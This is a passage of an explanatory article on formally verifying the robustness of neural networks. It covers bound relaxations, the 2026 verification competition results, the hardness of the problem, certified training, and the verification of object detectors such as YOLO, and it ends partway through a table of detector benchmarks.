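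The convex restriction that Bastani and colleagues used covers only part of the region, so its minimum can be too high. At ε = 0.35 it gives 0.3, because it leaves out the point (0.35, 0.35), where the margin is 0.2. The difference also appears in the radius that each method reports for the small network:

| Method | Lowest margin at ε = 0.35 | Radius | Is the radius certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
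| Intervals | −0.5 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Linear bounds | −0.1 | 0.333 | Yes |
| Splitting on the sign of z1 | 0.2 | 0.375 | Yes |
| Convex restriction | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |

Up to a radius of 0.25, h1 is off everywhere and all four methods give the same lowest margin. Beyond that, intervals give 3 − 10ε, which reaches zero at 0.30, and linear bounds give 2 − 6ε, which reaches zero at 0.333. Splitting gives the smaller of 1 − 2ε and 3 − 8ε, which reaches zero at the true radius, 0.375. The restriction gives only 1 − 2ε, which reaches zero at 0.5, so it overestimates the radius.

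Because a relaxation can't certify an input that isn't robust, a certificate from any one relaxation is enough, even if others fail. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) uses this to save time by running a fast relaxation first and a slower, tighter one only on the inputs that remain. On one digit classifier, the slower method alone certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes, while the two together certified 36% in 72 minutes. In theory, the slower method should have certified every input that the fast one did, but its calculation never converged on some of them. An attack had shown that at most 48% of the inputs could be robust, so 12% remained undecided.

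### The leading verifiers in 2026

Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT as the top four tools in the 2026 competition. All four combine relaxation with splitting but organise the search differently.

α,β-CROWN combines the optimised slopes of α-CROWN with the β terms for splits, and runs branch and bound on graphics processors. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real state of the network satisfies but some of the impossible states in the relaxation do not. Each one removes part of the slack without the cost of another split. For smaller networks, the verifier can switch to mixed-integer programming and take its limits l and u from α-CROWN.

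NeuralSAT organises the splits like a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, represent each ReLU's state as a true-or-false variable and use linear programming and linear bounds to test each partial assignment. Suppose NeuralSAT has set ReLUs 3, 8 and 20 to on and the bounds show that no counterexample is possible. If the states of 3 and 20 were enough to show this, the program records that no counterexample has both of them on. In any other branch where ReLU 3 is on, it can then set ReLU 20 to off without testing the alternative. It also restarts from time to time with a different order of splits, but keeps what it has recorded.

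Duong and colleagues think Reluplex scaled poorly partly because it lacked this kind of learning. It handled most ReLU cases inside its arithmetic solver, where the outer SAT search couldn't draw general conclusions from them. On a difficult benchmark, learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems. NeuralSAT's bounds are largely the same as those of the top-placed tool, α,β-CROWN. According to LeCates and Wu, both tools use the same software library for α-CROWN.

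PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, passes zonotopes forward through the network. A zonotope describes each neuron as a fixed value plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. In the small network at ε = 0.35, z1 is −0.5 + 0.35·e1 + 0.35·e2 and z2 is 1 + 0.35·e1 − 0.35·e2. Because both formulas contain the same e1 and e2, they preserve the dependence between z1 and z2 that intervals lose. For each unstable ReLU, PyRAT adds an unknown to cover the approximation error. It splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks. On an ordinary processor, it also accounts for rounding errors.

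Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University entered, uses nearly all of these techniques: bound propagation with optimised slopes, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on graphics processors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent.

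## How large a network can be verified, and what sets the limit?

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex, which needed 110 hours for its 41 proofs about distant, slower aircraft. In the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, three verifiers settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, including those about distant aircraft, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. But each of these networks has only 300 ReLUs and five inputs. No known method stays fast on every larger network, and there is good reason to think none exists.

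### A logic formula as a network

Deciding whether a region contains a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues argued this in the Reluplex paper by turning 3-SAT, a problem already known to be hard, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all.

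One hidden layer is enough for the conversion. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause becomes a ReLU. For the clause above, the ReLU is

max(0, r − p − q)

The clause's ReLU outputs 1 if p and q are false and r is true, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. The network's first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause ReLUs, so when every input is zero or one, y1 equals 1 exactly when every clause holds.

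Inputs between 0 and 1 would spoil this. If every input is 0.5, all the clause ReLUs output 0 and y1 is 1, whatever the formula. Two more ReLUs per variable close the loophole, because

max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5)

is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output, y2, is the sum of these terms. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.

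A 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses can be encoded as a network with only m + 2n ReLUs, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm does.

The other half of the claim is that the problem is no harder than 3-SAT. This requires every "yes", meaning that a counterexample exists, to have evidence that a computer can check quickly. The evidence can be a list of which ReLUs are on at the counterexample, since fixing them leaves only a linear program. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof and proved that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer. A proof of robustness needs a "no", and nobody knows a form of evidence for "no" that is always short.

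These results describe the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable. Four verifiers solved all 100, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per network. PyRAT found solutions for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 39 of the other 50 unsatisfiable.

### Unstable neurons, radius and depth

For a given network and region, the amount of computation depends mostly on the number of unstable neurons and the tightness of the bounds. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) describe the computation for exact verification as exponential in the number of unstable neurons, since each one can double the number of cases. The digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified in a few seconds per image could therefore have up to 2^121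 cases on an average image, but good bounds allowed the verifier to resolve most of them together.

Bounds loosen as the radius grows. The upper line that linear bounds draw over an unstable ReLU is furthest from the true value where the ReLU's input is zero. The error there is

−l·u / (u − l)

where l and u are the limits on the input. For h1 in the small network, this is 0.17 at radius 0.35 and 0.61 at radius 0.7, so doubling the radius more than triples the error. A larger radius also makes more neurons unstable.

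Depth has a similar effect, which is easiest to see with intervals. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds these two values, the result is twice the first input and still lies between −2 and 2, but adding their intervals gives −4 to 4. After ten layers of sums and differences, the computed range would be −1,024 to 1,024, while the true range is −32 to 32.

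Linear bounds avoid this error because they keep track of the inputs. But they add a smaller error at every unstable ReLU, and later layers can magnify it. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable, which loosens the next layer's bounds further.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured how quickly CROWN's final bounds worsen with depth when they used intervals for some of the intermediate bounds. On a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, the final bounds hardly changed. With four layers they changed by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792.

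They had made this substitution to save memory, which also limits the size of network that can be verified. Most fast verifiers keep the whole network and its bounds on one graphics processor. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights, and computing CROWN bounds for a network containing this layer took nearly 27 GB. Splitting both the weights and the bounds between two processors halved the memory used on each. Splitting only the weights saved less memory, but gave exactly the same bounds as one processor. Splitting the weights helps less in branch and bound, where the adjustable slopes take up most of the memory.

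Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen save time by verifying similar images together. Their program analyses the region around each image separately up to an intermediate layer, then encloses several regions in one set and analyses that set through the remaining layers. If the joint proof fails, the program removes the image most likely to be responsible and tries again. This was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying images one at a time, though a few extra unstable neurons can cancel a saving of this size.

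### A ceiling for relaxations

Adjusting the slopes of linear bounds helps only up to a point. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier* (Salman et al., 2019) proves a limit for relaxations that treat each ReLU separately. The tightest such relaxation encloses every unstable ReLU in a triangle, so that the ReLU's output is at least 0, at least its input, and at most the upper line. No method of this kind can beat a linear program that uses all the triangles. Salman and colleagues solved such programs exactly and found that doing so did little to close the gap between certificates and attacks.

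In the small network at radius 0.35, the linear bounds had already reached this ceiling, with a lowest margin of −0.1.

Splitting gets past the ceiling. So does an inequality that relates a ReLU to something other than its own total input. For h1, one such inequality is

h1 ≤ (2/7)·(x1 + 0.35)

It holds throughout the region. When x1 is −0.35, h1 is always 0, and when x1 is 0.35, h1 is at most 0.2. In between, the largest possible h1 stays below the straight line joining these two values. Adding the inequality gives

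g ≥ 0.6 − x1/7 − x2 ≥ 0.2

which is the true minimum, so it proves robustness at radius 0.35 without a split. This is a small example of the cutting planes that α,β-CROWN uses. In a large network the difficulty is finding the few that help among a huge number of possible ones.

### What verifiers settled in 2026

The regular track of the 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, normally within a total of six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and the top four tools all used a machine with a 24 GB graphics processor. Tools get no bonus for speed. On each benchmark the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportional score, so the maximum total is 2,400.

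α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The fifth tool, NNV, scored 1,150.

Vibecheck had been in development for only two months, yet it settled 3,108 questions to α,β-CROWN's 3,164, and settled one more than α,β-CROWN on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Its techniques were mostly known already. One of its developers, Stanley Bak, helps to organise the competition and had written an earlier verifier, nnenum, an updated version of which came eleventh. A good part of a verifier's performance therefore seems to come from combining known methods and implementing them well, which takes much less work with AI programming agents such as Claude Code.

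Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA. It has won every year since 2021. It settled 2,575 questions in 2025, but the regular track had only 16 benchmarks that year, so the higher number in 2026 doesn't measure progress. Benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year are still on the organisers' list of ideas.

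The table shows selected 2026 benchmarks. "Settled" means the tool found either a proof or a valid counterexample. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack, then tries linear bounds with optimised slopes, and never splits.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | α,β-CROWN: proofs / counterexamples | α,β-CROWN settled | Vibecheck settled | SuperSimple settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
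| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 / 47 | 100% | 100% | 49.5% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 / 662 | 100% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Malware classifiers | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 121 / 29 | 100% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Digits and small photographs | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 25 / 127 | 84.4% | 84.4% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 / 33 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 16.5% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 / 38 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 17.5% |
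| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 / 36 | 80.0% | 48.9% | 0% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 / 0 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 0% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 / 0 | 100% | 88.9% | 0% |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of all the questions in the regular track. Nearly a third of them were about the tiny sentence classifiers, though, and without those the share is 91%.

A tool can settle a large share of the questions with few or no proofs. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the traffic-sign questions, all by finding counterexamples, and no tool proved any sign robust. The networks round many of their internal values to +1 or −1, and the largest perturbation radius was 15 grey levels.

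The shares also depend on which questions the proposers chose. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, they removed the images that simple linear bounds could already verify. This left harder questions than average, which is why SuperSimple proved none of them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these three benchmarks and four others, so the competition may favour the kinds of network that the team's own tool handles well.

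The CIFAR-100 results are an advance on the early papers' results for digit classifiers. One of the two networks is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 main layers. The time limit was 100 seconds per image.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

Parameter count alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG16, the largest network in the table, but only 61.5% of those for the vision transformers, which are among the smallest. VGG16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers.

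The size of the regions partly explains this. The VGG16 benchmark has only 18 questions, ranging from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. When one pixel varies, most of the network's neurons are likely to stay stable, so the verifier can treat them as fixed linear formulas. The verifier also had about 20 minutes per question, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers. The 18 proofs are therefore weak evidence about how well verification works on large networks.

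In the vision transformer benchmark, by contrast, all 3,072 input values can change by one grey level. A transformer divides the image into patches and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention, which multiplies values that depend on the image. Attention can't be split into a few linear pieces, so a verifier must also bound products and exponentials. The benchmark's networks are deliberately small, with two or three layers, and label only about 60% of photographs correctly.

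One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. The benchmark is poorly suited to checking those proofs, because its proposers removed the images for which an attack found an adversarial example. ACT also gave wrong answers on other benchmarks, so this result needs confirmation.

Other benchmarks show the same weak link between size and difficulty. Some image generators had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 questions about them. A benchmark on the stability of a drone controller used a network with only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 questions, but no other tool completed a proof.

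Two networks can even compute exactly the same function and differ in difficulty. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while every output stays the same. In the small network at radius 0.35, for example, h2 always equals z2, which lies between 0.3 and 1.7. One could replace it with

1 + max(0, z2 − 1) − max(0, 1 − z2)

This also equals z2, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. CROWN's usual slopes now give a lowest margin of −0.8 instead of −0.1, and even the best slopes give only −0.15. The robustness radius hasn't changed. In the competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 questions in a benchmark made with ReluSplitter, while SuperSimple settled 43%.

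### Training networks that are easier to verify

A network can be trained to have a form that is easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst examples that an attack finds. Brau and colleagues point out that this error is only a lower bound on the true worst error. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the error over the whole region, usually computed with interval arithmetic. The intervals are very loose on most networks, but certified training adjusts the weights to make them tighter.

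Training a network to have tight bounds lowers its accuracy, because the weights must also separate the classes and these aims conflict. Konstantin Kaulen's competition benchmark uses six networks trained with a recent method, MTL-IBP, which combines examples from an attack with interval bounds. α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that α,β-CROWN proves robust. The last column adds the unfinished cases, so it is the highest the true share could be.

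| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
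| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At a radius of 8/255, the better of the two CIFAR-10 networks is proved robust on only about a third of the images, and it labels just 57% correctly without an attack. The network that Bastani and colleagues tested on the same photographs in 2016 labelled 91% correctly, but tiny alterations changed most of its answers. At a radius of 2/255, the loss of accuracy is much smaller.

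Even for these specially trained networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, using about 35 days of computing in total. The unfinished checks also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network could still be more robust because it has more than twice as many unfinished checks.

Brau and colleagues describe networks that can be verified without a search. Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. If an answer has margin g, then no change to the input smaller than g/√2 in L2 distance can alter it. Running the network once gives both the answer and the certificate, whatever the network's size. The difficulty is in training the network to produce large margins without losing too much accuracy. An ordinary network also has a Lipschitz constant,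 but the easily calculated bound on it is usually so large that the certificate is almost useless.

### Language models

Language models are far larger than most of the networks in the competition, and their inputs are harder to enclose. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token sequences. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can run the model but cannot use its internal structure must, in the worst case, try every sequence. Practical proofs therefore need a set of inputs with a compact description.

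One such description uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model. For the sentence classifiers in the competition, a language model turns a sentence and various rewordings of it into embeddings, which a small network then classifies. The region is the smallest box containing all these embeddings. α,β-CROWN settled every question, but its proofs cover only the small network, which has 4,000 parameters, and not the language model. In 61% of the boxes it found a point that the small network misclassifies, though such a point need not correspond to any real sentence.

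*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applied verification inside GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Researchers often interpret such models by training simpler networks to imitate individual layers. Ladner and Althoff computed proven limits on how far an imitation can differ from its layer when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Special training tightened the limit for one layer by about 90%. Even then, of the 20 features most active in the imitation for the original sentence, only two or three could be proven to remain among the most active.

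These proofs cover one layer at a time. Verifiers could not yet propagate a region through the full model without the bounds becoming too loose, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from sampled sentences. They propose linking the layers by proving that every possible output of one block falls within the region verified for the next. For one layer they examined, the verified region was still about five times too small for this.

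## Why are object detectors harder to verify than classifiers?

Unlike a classifier, an object detector finds the objects in a picture and outputs a box, a class and a confidence for each, so a self-driving car can use one to locate pedestrians. Papers on adversarial examples also use "detector" for a program that tries to recognise manipulated inputs, but here it always means an object detector.

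Most of the proofs described so far work by showing that one number, the margin, stays above zero throughout a region. A detector has no obvious equivalent of the margin, and some of the steps that produce its answer happen outside the network.

### From an image to a list of boxes

YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", is a well-known family of one-stage detectors. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify each region, while YOLO predicts all its boxes in a single pass through the network, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. The steps below use the sizes of a small version of YOLOv2 that Ladner and colleagues describe among the benchmarks of the 2026 competition:

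1. The input is a colour image of 52 × 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers.
2. The network divides the image into a grid of 13 × 13 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, 845 in total. Each box comes with 25 numbers: two for the position of its centre, two for its width and height, a confidence that it contains an object, and 20 class scores.
3. The program discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold.
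4. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates, since several boxes often find the same object. The program keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and then does the same with the most confident box that is left.
5. The boxes that survive form the final list. It can have any length, including zero.

Programs usually measure overlap with intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap.

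Many detectors need one more conversion after step 2. Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026), in *IoUCert*, explain that YOLO and the similar detector SSD start from a fixed set of template boxes, called anchors. The network outputs only how far each box should differ from its anchor, and a non-linear formula turns these offsets into a position and a size.

### Hundreds of boxes and no single margin

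Standard YOLO networks take colour images of 640 × 640 pixels, which is about 1.2 million input values, 400 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, estimate that even basic bound propagation on such a network may need more than 5,000 GB of memory. The graphics processors in the 2026 competition had 24 GB. *ROSAR*, a 2024 paper on detecting objects in sonar images, also describes verifying real-world detectors as infeasible in most cases, at least with limited resources.

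Size would be a problem for a classifier with equally large images too. The structure of the output creates further problems that a small detector shares. A classifier's margin covers every wrong label in one number. In a detector, a box is useful only if it passes several tests at once, and any of several hundred boxes might be the one that passes. One can still combine the tests into a single number for each object:

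m = max over all boxes of min(confidence − its threshold, class margin, IoU − required overlap)

If m is positive everywhere in the region, at least one box finds the object on every image in it. But each max and min adds cases to check, as ReLUs do, and IoU is a nonlinear function of the outputs. If the picture contains five pedestrians, m has to be positive for all five on the same altered image. Even then, m describes the boxes before suppression, which may delete the correct one.

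A verifier also can't always determine which box the detector will report. Suppose there is only one object and the detector reports its most confident box. Bound propagation gives a range for each box's confidence. In an example from Brückner and colleagues, one box's confidence is between 0.5 and 0.9 and another's is between 0.7 and 0.8, so either could be the highest. Their verifier therefore checks every box that might be the most confident, and reports the detector as robust only if all the candidates are correct. Loose bounds make robustness harder to prove because they widen the range of each box's position and add candidates.

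Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant makes it possible to certify a classifier's robustness in a single run, but this approach doesn't carry over directly to detectors either. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) built a detector with this constraint and found it more robust against attacks, but they offer no certificates. They constrained only the part that predicts classes, not the part that predicts box positions, because it is still unclear how well such networks can predict continuous quantities. They say guarantees are difficult to obtain because of the box predictions, IoU and non-maximum suppression.

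### What counts as a correct detection?

A detector's output can change in many ways, and only some of them matter.

Lébé and colleagues recount that researchers first developed attacks on classifiers and later extended them to detectors, where an attack can target the class, the position, the confidence or the suppression step. The TOG framework, by Chow and colleagues, distinguishes attacks by their effect. A vanishing attack makes the detector miss objects, a fabrication attack makes it report objects that aren't there, and a mislabelling attack makes it assign objects the wrong class. Other attacks slow the detector down.

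Verification papers differ in which of these failures they rule out. *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), one of the earlier papers, studies the detection of runways from an approaching aircraft. It is by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The table compares its definition with three others.

| Who uses the definition | When a detection is correct |
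|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | The most confident box overlaps the true box enough |
| Brückner and colleagues | Exactly one box is left at the end, with the right class, a high enough class score and enough overlap |
| Liu, Chi and colleagues | At least one box left at the end has the right class and enough overlap |
| The competition's YOLO benchmark | Before suppression, at least one box predicts the same object with enough confidence |

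If the detector finds a pedestrian and also reports a second one who doesn't exist, it fails the second definition and passes the third. The second definition is also harder to verify. To prove that at least one box is right, a verifier can consider only a single good box. To prove that exactly one box is left, it also has to show that each of the other 844 either stays below the confidence threshold or is discarded in favor of the good one. Brückner and colleagues avoid most of this work by assuming that the picture contains one object and that the detector reports only its most confident box.

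The right definition depends on the application. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) focuses on missed objects, because investigations of fatal collisions involving autonomous vehicles repeatedly found that the vehicle had failed to detect something. *Hallucination In Object Detection* (2021) considers systems that check whether a part is present in a machine, or whether an instrument is missing after surgery. A false detection is the serious error there, because it hides that something is missing. If the detector misses a part that is present, a person only has to check, and detecting the same part twice does no harm.

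Sometimes IoU is the wrong measure of overlap for the task. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes a landing system in which a second step estimates the aircraft's position from the corners of the runway, so the box must enclose the whole runway. If the true box is 10 × 10, a centred 8 × 8 box has an IoU of 0.64 and cuts off all four corners, while a centred 12 × 12 box has an IoU of 0.69 and encloses them. Only the larger box is usable, although the IoUs are close. The paper therefore adds a second measure, the share of the true box that the predicted box covers, which is 0.64 for the smaller box and 1 for the larger one. This measure never falls as the box grows, so it is easier to bound than IoU. It is not enough on its own, because a box around the entire picture also scores 1.

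*veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detection system, calls the choice of properties a central challenge in verifying any system that learns from data. The study draws its properties from situations where a failure would do the most damage.

### How suppression lets one box decide for others

Suppose two people stand close together in a picture. The first person's true box extends from 0 to 10 horizontally, and the second person's from 8 to 18. The network proposes three boxes of the class "person". All the boxes have the same top and bottom edges, 10 units apart. Suppression deletes a box if its IoU with a higher-confidence box that has been kept is at least 0.5, and a detection counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

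| Box | Left and right edges | Confidence | IoU with first person | IoU with second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 11 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| B | 4 and 14 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| C | 7 and 17 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The program starts with A, the most confident box. A and B have an IoU of 0.54, so it deletes B. A and C have an IoU of only 0.25, so it keeps C. The final list contains A and C, and the detector has found both people.

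Now suppose a small change to the image raises B's confidence from 0.78 to 0.81 without moving any box or changing the confidence of A or C. The program starts with B and deletes A and C, because each has an IoU of 0.54 with B. Only B remains, and it doesn't overlap enough of either person, so the detector misses both.

A verifier therefore has to consider which boxes might outrank which others, instead of checking them one at a time. 845 boxes form 356,590 pairs, although most pairs are too far apart to matter. The length of the list also changes within the region, while verification tools are normally built for networks with a fixed set of outputs. Liu, Chi and colleagues write that non-maximum suppression generally falls outside the scope of current formal verification methods.

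Their own method includes the step without tracing every possible order of deletions. Given a range for every output, it looks for a box that is correct throughout those ranges and that no incorrect box could delete. If such a box exists, the detector always finds the object, because either the box survives or a more confident box that is also correct replaces it. Gurobi searches for the worst case, using binary variables for the comparisons and quadratic constraints for the areas.

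This check is sound, but it can fail to prove a true result. Suppose each confidence in the example can vary by only 0.005. A always outranks B, so the check proves that the detector finds the first person. The detector always finds the second person too, because A deletes B before B can delete C. The check doesn't account for that deletion, so it rejects C because B is incorrect, has higher confidence than C and overlaps C too much.

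The check also needs the output ranges as a starting point. For full-size YOLO networks, Liu, Chi and colleagues estimate these ranges by sampling, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

### Bounding the overlap

IoU is difficult to bound even for a single box. It divides the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and both areas depend on products of widths and heights. Suppose the true box has edges at 0 and 10 in both directions, and the predicted box matches it except for the right edge. As that edge moves from 9 to 10 to 11, the IoU rises from 0.90 to 1 and then falls to 0.91, so it is neither monotone nor convex. It falls further to 0.67 at 15 and 0.50 at 20. It isn't concave either, because the value at 15 is below 0.75, the average of the values at 10 and 20.

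Now let each of the four predicted edges lie up to 1 unit inside or outside the true one. What is the lowest possible IoU? Interval arithmetic bounds each operation separately:

- The predicted box measures between 8 × 8 and 12 × 12, so its area is between 64 and 144.
- The shared area is between 64 and 100.
- The area the boxes cover together is the sum of their areas minus the shared area, so it is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180.
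- The IoU is at least 64/180 = 0.36.

No predicted box has an IoU this low, because the calculation combines the shared area from the 8 × 8 box with the predicted area from the 12 × 12 box. Intervals caused the same kind of error in the small network. The upper bound is even worse, at 100/64 = 1.56, although IoU can never exceed 1.

Cohen and colleagues found a way to bound the whole IoU function at once. They showed that IoU rises as an edge approaches its true position and falls as it moves away, wherever the other three edges are. IoU is therefore highest when every edge is as close as possible to its true position. It is lowest when every edge is at one end of its range, which leaves 16 combinations to try. In the example, the IoU is 0.69 with all four edges outside and 0.64 with all four inside, and every mixture lies between these values, so the exact lower bound is 0.64.

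If the task requires an IoU of at least 0.5, bounding each operation separately can't prove the detection correct, but bounding the whole function can.

The same edge movement lowers IoU more for a small object. If each edge can move by 1 unit, IoU can fall to 0.87 for a 30 × 30 box and to 0.44 for a 6 × 6 box.

The bound of 0.64 is exact only if the four edges can move independently. In a detector with anchors, the network determines the centre and size of the box, which in turn determine the edges. Suppose the centre can move by 0.5 in each direction, and the width and height can each be between 9 and 11. Each edge can still move by 1 unit, so the method above gives 0.64 again. But an 8 × 8 box is no longer possible, and the true minimum is 0.81. Brückner and colleagues get this tighter bound by using the limits on the centre and size directly, instead of converting them into a separate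 range for each edge. They prove that the highest and lowest IoU always occur among a finite set of critical points, which they count as 169, so the calculation takes a fixed amount of time.

### Runways and digits

Cohen and colleagues first called their method IBP IoU and later VerifIoU. It uses an existing verifier to compute a range for each edge of the predicted box, then bounds the IoU with one of two schemes. The "vanilla" scheme bounds each operation separately, and the "optimal" scheme bounds the whole function.

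They tested it on 40 synthetic images, each 256 × 256 pixels, of the approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather. The images came from LARD, a public collection of runway images. The detector was a small convolutional network that output only four numbers, the edges of one box. The table gives the share of boxes for which each scheme proved an IoU of at least 0.5, using edge ranges computed by CROWN, the linear-bound method.

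| Change to the image | Size of the change | Vanilla scheme | Optimal scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, each value varies separately | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness, all values shift together | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
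| | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

At the lowest noise level, the optimal scheme verified almost four times as many boxes as the vanilla one, using the same ranges from the same network. The extra time it took was negligible compared with the time CROWN needed for the network itself.

The bounds on the network matter just as much. When Cohen and colleagues replaced CROWN with CROWN-IBP, a cheaper method that relies partly on intervals, the share of boxes that the optimal scheme proved at the lowest noise level fell from 97.2% to 8.3%. With intervals alone, neither scheme proved any box. Results were similar for a second network, which located a handwritten digit on a black background. At a noise level of 0.0004, the optimal scheme with CROWN proved 66.6% of the digits' boxes and the vanilla scheme proved none.

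These noise levels are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, 0.0004 is about a tenth of one grey level, too small for an ordinary image file to store. The proofs for brightness cover larger changes, up to two grey levels, probably because a brightness shift is a single number applied to every pixel. This detector also avoids most of the difficulties described above, since it predicts one box for one object and has no suppression step. Brückner and colleagues describe networks of this kind as toy models that lack the structure of real detectors.

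Stability also varied along the approach. When the aircraft was far from the runway, a brightness change of 0.002 reduced the guaranteed IoU to 0.34 in one image. Cohen and colleagues call this a design flaw of the small network. The size of the runway in the picture probably contributes, because the smallest true boxes covered only 70 pixels, roughly 8 × 9, and small boxes lose overlap quickly. Cohen and colleagues leave open at what distance a detector should be expected to be stable, and what IoU to require.

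In practice, a second network would take the image cropped to the box and find the runway's corners. Cohen and colleagues compared their results with published ones for such a network. Their detector was provably stable on all the images they considered at a noise level of 0.0002, but the second network reached 100% only at 0.00000001, which limits the combined system.

### The competition's detector benchmarks

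The 2026 competition had three benchmarks with detectors. The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN, which no other tool beat on any of the three.

| Benchmark | Questions | Input values that vary | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small YOLOv2 | 72 | 8,112 | 66 | 0 |
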